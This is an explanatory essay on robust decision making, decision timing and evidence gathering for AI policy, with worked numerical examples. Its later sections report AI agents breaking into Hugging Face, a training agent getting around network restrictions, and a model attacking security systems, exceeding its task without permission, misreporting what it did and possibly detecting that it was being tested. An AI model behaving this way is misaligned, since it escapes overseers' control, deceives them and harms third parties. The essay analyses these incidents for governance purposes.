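An official can work through three policies in three futures by hand, but a real choice about AI may depend on dozens of uncertain quantities, which have far too many combinations for that. In robust decision making (RDM), a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts use a computer to test policies in hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many different futures even if it is best in none.

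In planning, experts usually agree first on what is likely to happen, and officials then choose the policy that suits that forecast best. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts start with a policy and look for what would make it fail. Marchau and colleagues describe this as agreeing on decisions instead of assumptions, because people who expect very different futures may still find a policy they can all accept. Lempert (2019) says in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computing is meant to improve decisions, not predictions.

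### How the method works

1. The parties to the decision list their goals, the policies open to them, the uncertainties, and the causal relations that connect policies to results.
2. A computer simulates each policy in many futures, each of which combines different values of the uncertain quantities.
3. Analysts look for the conditions under which a policy fails. A program searches the results for a short description, such as "low rainfall and high demand", that fits most of the failures and few of the successes.
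4. The parties compare what each policy achieves with what it costs.
5. They revise the policies to deal with the failures, add futures that might defeat the new versions, and test again.

The second step uses what RAND researchers call exploratory modelling, which means working out what would follow from each of many sets of assumptions without treating any set as correct. Modellers more commonly build a model from what they know about a system, check it against reality, and then use it to predict. Exploratory modelling came out of debates at RAND in the 1980s about simulations, including those of combat, that nobody could properly check.

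Analysts can rank the policies by minimax regret, but they more often prefer the policy that does well enough in the largest number of futures. This rule keeps a single extreme future from determining the choice, but it can also favor a policy that risks disaster. Suppose one policy works in 99 futures out of 100 and ruins the country in the last, while another narrowly misses its target in five futures and never does worse. The first policy ranks higher because it succeeds in more futures. Anyone using the rule for AI should therefore also set a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be.

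### A completed study of the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began to study whether the river could meet their needs until 2060, and they used Robust Decision Making (RDM) to find where their plans might fail.

The 23,508 futures combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow, six projections of demand and two ways of operating the reservoirs. The flows came from historical records, evidence about earlier climates, and climate models. The bureau used its existing model of the river and the 12 main reservoirs to simulate each future month by month.

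One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Existing management typically failed to do so if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year overall (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) and less than 13 million during some eight-year period. Similar conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so people could take the danger seriously without accepting a particular climate forecast.

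The participants then put together four packages of measures such as desalination, recycling waste water and saving water on farms. The simulated managers added measures one at a time when the reservoirs or the river fell below set levels. In futures with a declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year by 2060. A package with more environmentally friendly measures protected the lake less well, but its cost stayed between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion.

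In a follow-up study in 2015, Evan Bloom varied how early the managers acted, using the package with the most measures.

| Policy | Futures in which it missed its goals |
|---|---|
| Existing management | 54% |
| Add measures at the original study's trigger levels | 48% |
| Add measures much earlier | 19% |
| Carry out every measure whatever happens | 11% |

Carrying out every measure fails least often but wastes a lot of money if the river stays full. Acting on triggers avoids much of this waste, although the managers still do too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

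The states and the bureau went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30 per cent or more, all the packages would probably be insufficient, and the region would need larger changes such as water markets or new technology.

The study gave the parties a shared account of what would go wrong and when. Nobody knows what they would have chosen with an ordinary forecast, so the study cannot show that they chose better without one. Researchers have done some evaluations of RDM in laboratories and with real planners, but they need to do many more, according to the account of the method in Marchau and colleagues' book.

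### A small example for AI

Suppose a government's safety rule for AI systems stops working if their capability grows more than eightfold before regulators respond. Eightfold growth takes three doublings, so a policy fails if capability doubles in less than a third of the longest time regulators might take to respond. A policy of reviewing the rule every two years therefore fails if capability doubles in under 8 months, while a policy of responding within six months of a trigger (an event or measurement fixed in advance) fails only if capability doubles in under 2 months.

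The next table applies METR's three estimates of how fast AI's time horizon has doubled.

| Models in the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 6.4 months | 13-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 48-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Since 2024 | 2.9 months | About 290-fold | 4.1-fold |

Under all three estimates, the two-year review fails and the six-month response passes, so the government can reject the two-year review without deciding which estimate is right.

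But it does have to decide what to measure. An eightfold limit can't be applied directly to the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Naam's figure of about five index points for each doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon gives a way to convert it. Eightfold growth is three doublings, or about 15 points, which take roughly 13 months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Two years would still be too long and six months short enough.

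Both measures may be wrong for the rule. If its purpose is to prevent fraud by AI agents, the government should care how much fraud they can commit outside tests. If that amount doubled every ten months, it would grow a little over fivefold in two years, which is below the limit of eightfold, so the two-year review would be good enough. The limit is also a judgement. If the rule stopped working after fourfold growth, even the six-month response would fail at METR's shortest doubling time.

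So far the only uncertainty in the example is the doubling time. A second is how long regulators take to learn that capability has reached the trigger. Combining five doubling times (1.5, 2.9, 4.3, 6.4 and 12 months) with four delays (0, 3, 6 and 12 months) gives 20 futures. The costs in the next table are invented.

| Policy | Futures in which it fails | Fails if capability doubles in under | Cost a year |
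|---|---|---|---|
| Review every two years | 16 of 20 | 8 months | $2m |
| Review every year | 8 of 20 | 4 months | $4m |
| Respond within six months of learning of the trigger | 8 of 20 | 2 months with no delay, 6 months with a year's delay | $6m |
| Respond within three months, and make developers report within three | 3 of 20 | 1 month with no delay, 2 months otherwise | $12m |

The yearly review and the six-month response fail equally often, but in different futures. Only the six-month response works if capability doubles every 2.9 months and developers tell regulators immediately, while only the yearly review works if capability doubles every 4.3 months and developers tell them a year late. The government should therefore find out how quickly developers would report before it pays extra for the trigger.

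The last policy is a revision designed to deal with these failures. Regulators draft the new rules in advance, which cuts their response time to three months, and the law sets a deadline for reports. It costs $8 million a year more than the yearly review and fails in five fewer futures. It helps only if capability doubles in under four months, so anyone confident that progress will be slower has no reason to pay for it.

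### How far anyone has done this for AI

There are more proposals to use these methods for AI than results from using them. In a 2025 paper, Lempert argues that under deep uncertainty, analysis that relies on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. His subject is how experts should advise a rapidly changing society, rather than which AI policies perform well in simulations. *Rebooting AI Governance* proposes applying the same family of methods to AI. In 2026, another proponent of building exploratory models for AI governance knew of nobody who was already doing so.

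*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026) comes closer to a practical plan. Governments already work out which capabilities they would need in many kinds of emergency, as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency has done with its list of target capabilities. Doing the same for a wide set of AI scenarios would produce a list far longer than any government could afford. The paper recommends using RDM to choose from it, favouring capabilities that are useful in many futures and those that protect cheaply against the worst ones. It warns that without such a process, governments may just react to whichever risk has their attention.

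RAND has run exercises to test how people respond to AI crises. Girven reports that his team ran 52 exercises in a year, using nine scenarios. Shenk and colleagues ran ten with 119 participants, all on the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Such exercises can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a computer model, but nine scenarios are too few to find the point at which a policy starts to fail. The results could help analysts decide which policies and uncertainties to simulate.

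The causal relations in the first step are the hardest part to specify. The Bureau of Reclamation had a working model of its river, but nobody has an equivalent for AI and the economy. In an early RDM study of climate policy, Lempert and David Robalino showed how analysts can proceed without one. They simulated businesses deciding whether to adopt cleaner sources of energy, and varied 30 uncertain quantities, such as how quickly businesses learn from each other. They used a search program to pick 1,611 combinations of values that were as different as possible but still fitted economic theory and reproduced what had happened between 1950 and 2000. Across these combinations, simulated emissions in the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten.

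A carbon tax alone worked best if new technology spread easily or climate change did little damage. Otherwise, a tax combined with subsidies for clean technology worked better. The combination was also more robust, because it did nearly as well as the tax alone in the first set of futures and much better in the rest.

Analysts could build a similar model of firms adopting AI and keep the versions that match how quickly firms took up computers or electric motors. That would assume AI spreads like earlier technologies, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues deny, so the analysts would also need versions that drop this assumption. According to Marchau and colleagues' book, building models often costs too much for RDM to be practical.

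### Robust policies without a simulation

Several groups have instead listed policies they expect to help in very different futures. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage later. They sort resilience measures into four groups and call the first three "no regret".

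| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Resilience of society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets |
| Foundations for defence and good policy | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, international cooperation |
| Measures that help whatever AI becomes | Early warning, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, encouraging defenders to use AI |
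| Measures that help if AI is a normal technology | Competition, open models, several regulators instead of one |

They keep the fourth group separate because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also say that the opposite policy, restricting powerful AI to a few developers, would fail if someone leaked a model's weights, if methods for keeping models under control stopped working, or if a hostile state learned to train its own. This is the third step of RDM, done by reasoning alone. It identifies ways a policy could fail, but not thresholds such as how fast training costs would have to fall before restrictions stopped working.

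The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) draws on a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. It lists six options for the American government:

- define advanced AI by what it can do, and agree on signs that it is getting close
- build the government's own capacity to test AI systems
- plan and rehearse for emergencies
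- set up regular exchanges of information with developers
- create a central office to coordinate work on AI risks, partly modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center
- work more closely with allies

The participants disagreed about when AGI might arrive but broadly agreed that "no-regrets" actions are valuable. These actions overlap with Narayanan and Kapoor's list, which is good evidence that people with different expectations can support some of the same measures. The overlap is weaker evidence that the measures would work, because neither group tested them.

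Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that an all-out race to AGI between rival powers is dangerous in itself, because a state that expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage may take desperate risks. They model their strategy on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry and its supporting systems harder to disrupt, and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. An attacker would then have less to gain, and coming second in the race would be less disastrous.

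"AGI Rideout" by Frelinger and Mueller proposes a strategy for the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options as possible. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down. The strategy could fail if a rival saw the new defences as preparation for an attack. It could also fail if the main danger were systems that escape everyone's control, because deterring other states would not be enough. A simulation could vary how rivals react and show how suspicious they could become before the strategy failed.

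### Whether "no-regret" survives the costs

A no-regret policy is worth its cost in every future considered. The term has a looser meaning in the lists. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to policies that will help in any future, and the Federation of American Scientists applies it to policies that improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions. A policy can meet both descriptions and still cost more than it is worth, and the federation's list of options gives no costs. The table compares two measures, using invented figures for one year.

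| Measure | Cost | Benefit if AI causes few problems | Benefit if AI causes a major crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | $20m | $30m | $200m |
| Central coordination office | $100m | $10m | $2bn |

Incident reports are worth their cost in both futures, so they are a no-regret policy. The office also helps in both, but if there are few problems, its benefits fall $90 million short of its cost. It is more like insurance, and a government should pay for it if the chance of a crisis is above about 4.5 per cent. That case may be easy to make, but unlike the case for a no-regret policy, it depends on how likely a crisis is.

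Whether a measure is worth its cost also depends on what else a government does. Suppose two early-warning systems cost $40 million each, and either would prevent the same $60 million of damage. Each is worth buying alone, but buying both loses $20 million. When money is short, a measure that is worth its price can still be a mistake if it takes the place of a better one. The same applies to skilled staff, since an engineer who is testing AI models for the government cannot also be checking medical devices.

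Some policies have downsides that appear only in certain futures. Narayanan and Kapoor's third group includes encouraging defenders to use AI, but a company that lets an AI agent search its software for weaknesses gives that agent access to its most sensitive systems. If the agent proves unreliable, the company may be worse off. Protecting "equitable labor markets" could mean anything from enforcing existing law to paying large subsidies. Protection for whistleblowers and rehearsals for emergencies are the strongest candidates for no-regret policies, because they cost little and would be useful in accidents unrelated to AI.

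### Whether probabilities come back in

A sceptic can object that RDM still depends on probabilities, which are hidden in the choice of futures. In the safety-rule example, the two-year review fails in 16 of 20 futures, or 80 per cent. If the analysts had added doubling times of 15, 18 and 24 months, each with the same four delays, it would fail in 16 of 32, or only half. Counting futures treats them as equally important, so it has the same weakness as giving them equal probabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* asks for a "representative" set of AI scenarios, but nobody can tell whether a set is representative without some idea of which futures are likely.

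RDM's defenders can reply that the main result is the condition under which a policy fails, not the count. The two-year review fails if capability doubles in under 8 months, and that stays true however many slow futures the analysts add. As in the study of Boston's reservoirs, people then have to judge only how likely the failure condition is, and an official who puts it at 60 per cent and one who puts it at 95 per cent can both reject the review. Helgeson notes that if officials start with an overconfident forecast instead, they will design policies only for the futures that are likely under that forecast and never look at the others.

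Analysts can also introduce explicit probabilities at the end. For the climate study, they drew a map showing which policy was better for each combination of the probability that technology would spread with difficulty and the probability that climate damage would be high. Readers could find their own beliefs on the map and see whether changing them would change the choice. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines both approaches, using 100 versions of a climate and economic model. It uses probabilities to average over uncertain quantities within each version, but it assigns no probabilities to the versions themselves and picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. This favours cutting emissions faster.

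The reply still requires some judgement about likelihood. An analyst who includes a doubling time of 1.5 months but not one of a week has decided that the one-week case is not worth guarding against. That decision requires less knowledge than an exact probability, but it can determine the result under minimax regret, because the most extreme futures often produce the largest regrets.

A future that the model cannot represent is harder to deal with. Robalino and Lempert had based their conclusions on only six of their 30 uncertain quantities, so they used a program to search the others for a future that would contradict those conclusions. The program ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none, but it could vary only what was in the model. In the safety rule example, varying the doubling times and delays cannot represent a developer hiding its best system from regulators,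 and all four policies could fail if a developer did that.

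## Deciding when to act: waiting, triggers and gathering evidence

A government that has chosen a policy still has to decide when to adopt it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why the timing is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. For example, Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time people see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

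Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the same problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government that acts too early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, so a model can become more capable without crossing the limit. Waiting can also fail, for example if a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights before the government acts.

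### What it is worth to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why it can be better to delay an irreversible decision. Preserving a wilderness leaves open the choice to build on it later, whereas building on it is permanent. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value, even for someone who cares only about average results. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible commitment.

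Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights (all figures are invented). Publishing now would bring 10 points of benefit in the first year. The model has a 70 per cent chance of being harmless, in which case publishing would bring another 50 points in later years. If the model is dangerous, publishing would do 100 points of harm in those years. The expected value is 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100, or 15 points, so publishing now is better than never publishing.

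If the company can find out within a year whether the model is dangerous, it can wait and publish only if the model is harmless. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 50, or 35 points. Waiting a year without learning anything would be worth only 5 points, so the quasi-option value is 30 points. The company should publish at once only if the benefits of the first year are worth more than that, which they might be if doctors needed the model to treat dying patients.

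Irreversibility favours waiting here because publication cannot be undone, but it can also favour acting early if doing nothing would cause permanent harm. Often both reasons apply. For example, *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) examines environmental rules that prevent irreversible damage but have costs that cannot be recovered. A licensing system for AI is similar because companies cannot get back what they spend on complying, and an accident that licensing would have prevented may do permanent harm.

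### Acting now or in a year

Suppose a possible danger from AI would cause 100 points of harm if it is real. A policy against it costs 15 points and would remove 90 per cent of the harm if adopted now. If the government waits a year, it will learn whether the danger is real and can skip the policy if it isn't, but adopting the policy then would remove only 50 per cent of the harm.

Let p be the chance that the danger is real. The expected costs, including any remaining harm, are:

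- Act now: 15 + 10p
- Wait a year, then act if the danger is real: (15 + 50)p = 65p
- Never act: 100p

| Chance that the danger is real | Act now | Wait a year | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 17 | 13 | 20 |
| 30% | 18 | 19.5 | 30 |
| 40% | 19 | 26 | 40 |

Acting now and waiting have the same expected loss when 15 = 55p, or when p is about 27 per cent. Below that, the government should wait. If it considered only acting now or never, it would act whenever p was above about 17 per cent. At 20 per cent, its expected loss would then be 4 points higher than if it waited.

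The threshold depends on how much of the harm or the cost the government could later undo. If late action removed 80 per cent of the harm, waiting would be better unless the chance of danger exceeded 60 per cent. If instead the government could recover 10 of the 15 points by repealing an unnecessary policy, acting now would cost 5 + 20p, and it should act at once if p was above about 11 per cent. A policy that is easy to repeal therefore needs much weaker evidence.

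The threshold also depends on how quickly people learn. If late action becomes less effective by 10 percentage points every three months, the threshold is 60 per cent when the evidence arrives after three months and 20 per cent when it takes 18 months. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the climate. Waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a high risk of sudden, lasting change favour early action.

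The evidence may also be wrong. Suppose that after a year, a test detects only 80 per cent of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of harmless cases. The expected cost of waiting is then 1.5 + 70.5p, and the threshold falls from 27 to about 22 per cent. If the year brings no useful evidence, the threshold falls to 17 per cent. Poor evidence is a serious possibility for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently in ordinary use.

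A government can also prepare while it waits. Suppose it spends 3 points drafting the rules and training inspectors now, so that late action removes 80 per cent of the harm instead of 50. The expected loss is then 3 + 35p, where p is the chance of danger. This is the lowest of any option if p is between 10 and 48 per cent.

### Learning by trying

People who wait learn only what emerges over time or from other people's experience. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of firms deciding whether to adopt AI, therefore treats running a pilot as a separate choice from waiting. A firm that waits can see how good AI becomes before paying for it, but doesn't learn how to use AI in its own business. A pilot lets it learn this at a limited cost. But either choice keeps an option open only if the firm can still decide later. Likewise, a government that plans to wait a year and then act doesn't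 have that option if its parliament takes three years to pass a law.

Society can learn about a dangerous technology by using more of it or by letting time pass. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines how a regulator should combine the two when a company knows more than the regulator and may not bear all the harm it causes. In the paper's model, nobody can reduce the technology's use once it has increased. Waiting is safer but delays the benefits. It can also reveal side effects that appear only with time, however many people use the technology.

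One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can expand the use of its technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the expansion, given what it knows. For example, it might allow an AI agent into 1,000 firms this quarter and 5,000 next quarter if few incidents occur. The company can still expand more slowly if it privately learns of a fault.

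Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result whatever else the company knows and however far it exaggerates gains relative to harms. They also prove that it is the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to depart from later. But the proof assumes that the regulator already has a probability that the technology is harmful, which people lack under radical uncertainty. It also covers only one company. A regulator with rivals abroad would have to consider whether its speed limit merely lets them get ahead.

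### What a trigger has to specify

A government that decides to wait can say in advance what would make it act. It should specify what to measure, what level would trigger action, who decides whether that level has been reached, and what happens next.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Payments that agents make without the customer's permission |
| Level | More than 5 in 100,000 payments in a month |
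| Who decides | The bank regulator, within seven days of receiving the figures |
| What follows | Customers must approve every payment over $1,000 until the rate has stayed below 2 in 100,000 for three months |

The right level for the trigger depends partly on the amount of data. Suppose the true rate is a harmless 2 in 100,000. If agents make 100,000 payments a month, chance alone will set off the trigger about once every five years. If they make a million a month, chance alone will almost never set it off.

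In the waiting example, a policy adopted after a year still causes a loss of 15 points whether or not the danger is real, and removes 50 points of harm if it is. The policy is therefore worth adopting once the chance of danger is above 15/50, or 30 per cent, so a government that insisted on proof would act too late.

AI companies call their own triggers "if-then commitments". For example, a developer may promise to tighten security and restrict access if a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of these frameworks contain such commitments. Several companies then added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had reached a threshold.

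The frameworks differ in how companies will respond to a given level of risk. Meta says it will not release a model whose risk is "high" and will stop developing one whose risk is "critical". Anthropic had not yet defined its fourth safety level in version 2.2 of its policy. Unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, AI companies typically do not put a number on the risk they would accept. Few outsiders have checked whether the companies keep their promises.

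*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies should also publish how they would get from a warning to a decision, because others need to know what to expect in an emergency. It cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. False alarms also make people distrust a trigger and press for weaker standards.

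Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file their if-then plans for a set of scenarios. Companies could lose a bond if they failed to act as promised. If a company would gain $500 million by ignoring a trigger and the authorities had a 60 per cent chance of finding out, the bond would have to exceed $833 million to make ignoring the trigger unprofitable.

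*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies using AI combine automatic triggers with a review every three or six months. Triggers allow a response between reviews, and reviewers can find dangers for which nobody wrote a trigger. Xavier has not tested the proposal.

### Triggers that came too late

Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how such triggers work in practice. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, OpenAI must then halt further development until its safeguards and security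 meet a matching standard.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, without waiting for proof that the model had reached the level.

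But OpenAI agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had never placed an earlier model at the Critical level. The trigger depended on how capable a model was, while the agents caused harm because OpenAI had not contained and supervised them properly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. After the attack, OpenAI extended the monitoring and paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. A second trigger, based on which tools and networks a model could reach, might have led OpenAI to take these steps earlier.

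The new monitoring came with a rule. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, so nobody has to prove that the danger is real.

A month later, on 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. That is five times as long as the August rule allowed, if the rule applied to this alarm and staff had not first judged it to be false. Detecting a problem quickly helps little if the response is slow. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its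 most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

### Triggers without an agreed consequence

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some work on Astra had continued under stricter controls since August, and OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. These steps may be consistent with a promise to halt "until" safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI decided both when the model had reached the threshold and when the safeguards were sufficient. Nobody outside the company could have used the framework to predict how long the halt would last or how much work it would cover.

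OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. Such a restriction is easier to impose than a ban, but OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

The choice of test can also determine whether a trigger goes off. OpenAI gave models very difficult tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56 per cent of tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite pattern in its own simulations, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra carried out a forbidden attack on software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of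 runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

Neither set of tests used OpenAI's normal safeguards, and the institute warned that the models may have behaved differently because they detected that they were in a simulation. Astra would have counted as safer than Sol under a trigger based on OpenAI's test, but as more dangerous under one based on the institute's. A trigger should therefore be tied to a specific test, or require a response if any of several tests gives a bad result.

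OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond its task without permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations.

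This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release because of its own tests, even when it expects to lose money by doing so. It is weaker evidence for triggers, because outsiders do not know what score would have been good enough. If OpenAI later releases a model with the same score, outsiders will not be able to tell.

### Triggers that companies redefine

In February 2026, Anthropic changed how it would respond to one of its triggers, a lack of adequate safeguards. It had pledged to pause development in that case, but under version 3.0 of its policy it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Mengesha had already noted that Anthropic's earlier proposals allowed it to lower some safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them.

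Cowen's objection to stopping, that rivals would continue, also supports this change. But at most one company can have a significant lead, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's new condition, only the leader would ever pause, and in a close race nobody would. A promise to pause if the other leading developers also pause would address the same worry and would let them all pause, even in a close race, provided each company could check what the others were doing.

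Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a trigger. OpenAI said in August that it needed to go beyond its current framework, which had focused on capabilities and given too little attention to conditions during training. A law could require six months' notice, or the agreement of an outside body, before a company relaxes a trigger. This would make it harder to weaken a promise just as it becomes expensive to keep. Changes that tighten a trigger could still take effect at once.

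### Gathering evidence as a policy

Triggers depend on measurements that somebody has to collect. In the waiting example, suppose the chance of danger is 20 per cent. A government that could never learn more would act now, with an expected loss of 17 points. If it could find out today whether the danger was real, it would act only if necessary, and its expected loss would fall to 5 points. Finding out today is therefore worth 12 points, but finding out in a year is worth only 4, because the expected loss from waiting until then is 13.

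Evidence is worth gathering only if it could change a decision. A study that could move the estimate only from 20 per cent to 18 or 22 would be worthless for this decision, because the government should wait in either case. The table lists four kinds of evidence and a decision that each could change.

| Evidence | Decision it could change |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | Whether people must approve what a certain kind of agent does |
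| Audits | Whether a regulator can rely on a developer's own tests |
| Tests by outside evaluators | Whether a developer should release a model, and to whom |
| Regular surveys of use | Which workers and regions to help first |

Incident reports are hard to interpret without surveys of how much AI agents are used. Suppose regulators receive 40 reports of unauthorised payments one year and 80 the next. If agents also made twice as many payments, their failure rate stayed the same, and tighter rules may be unnecessary. If they made the same number of payments, the failure rate doubled. Reports can also increase because companies have become more honest, and if a regulator punishes every company that files many reports, companies will soon report fewer incidents.

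Audits can show whether a company follows its policy. An auditor who had checked OpenAI's training runs in June might have noticed that some had no monitoring. Suppose 10 of a company's 300 runs are unmonitored. An auditor who checks 30 runs at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the 10, and checking 90 raises the chance to 97 per cent. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that finding no problems does not show that the risk is low, especially when testers have limited access or resources.

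Outside evaluators need different kinds of access for different decisions. Testing a model with its safeguards off, as the AI Security Institute does, helps to decide how closely a developer must guard the model during training and to estimate what thieves could do with its weights. To help decide whether to release the model to the public, evaluators also need to test it with the safeguards on. In either case, someone with the power to delay the release needs to receive the results before it happens.

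Surveys of AI use could help governments prepare for changes in employment. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, but use ranges from more than half the population in some countries to probably less than 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A national survey repeated every three months with the same questions could show in which occupations workers had started to hand over whole tasks to AI. A government could then offer retraining to workers in those occupations first.

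### What the law requires companies to reveal

Some laws already require developers to provide part of this evidence. The European Union's AI Act sets transparency and safety requirements for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 explains how developers can meet them. For the most advanced models, the code covers evaluations, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires transparency about developers' safety frameworks and about incidents.

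New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers must register from November 2026. Illinois has a narrower rule in its Human Rights Act, which since January 2026 has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal. This notice helps a worker decide whether to challenge a decision, but the state does not learn from it how many employers use AI this way.

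Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether the new laws had changed companies' behaviour or reduced the risks. To find out, a government would have to compare the number of incidents, relative to how much people used AI, before and after a law took effect. It therefore needs to start recording incidents and AI use before the law takes effect, because it cannot later count incidents that no one recorded.
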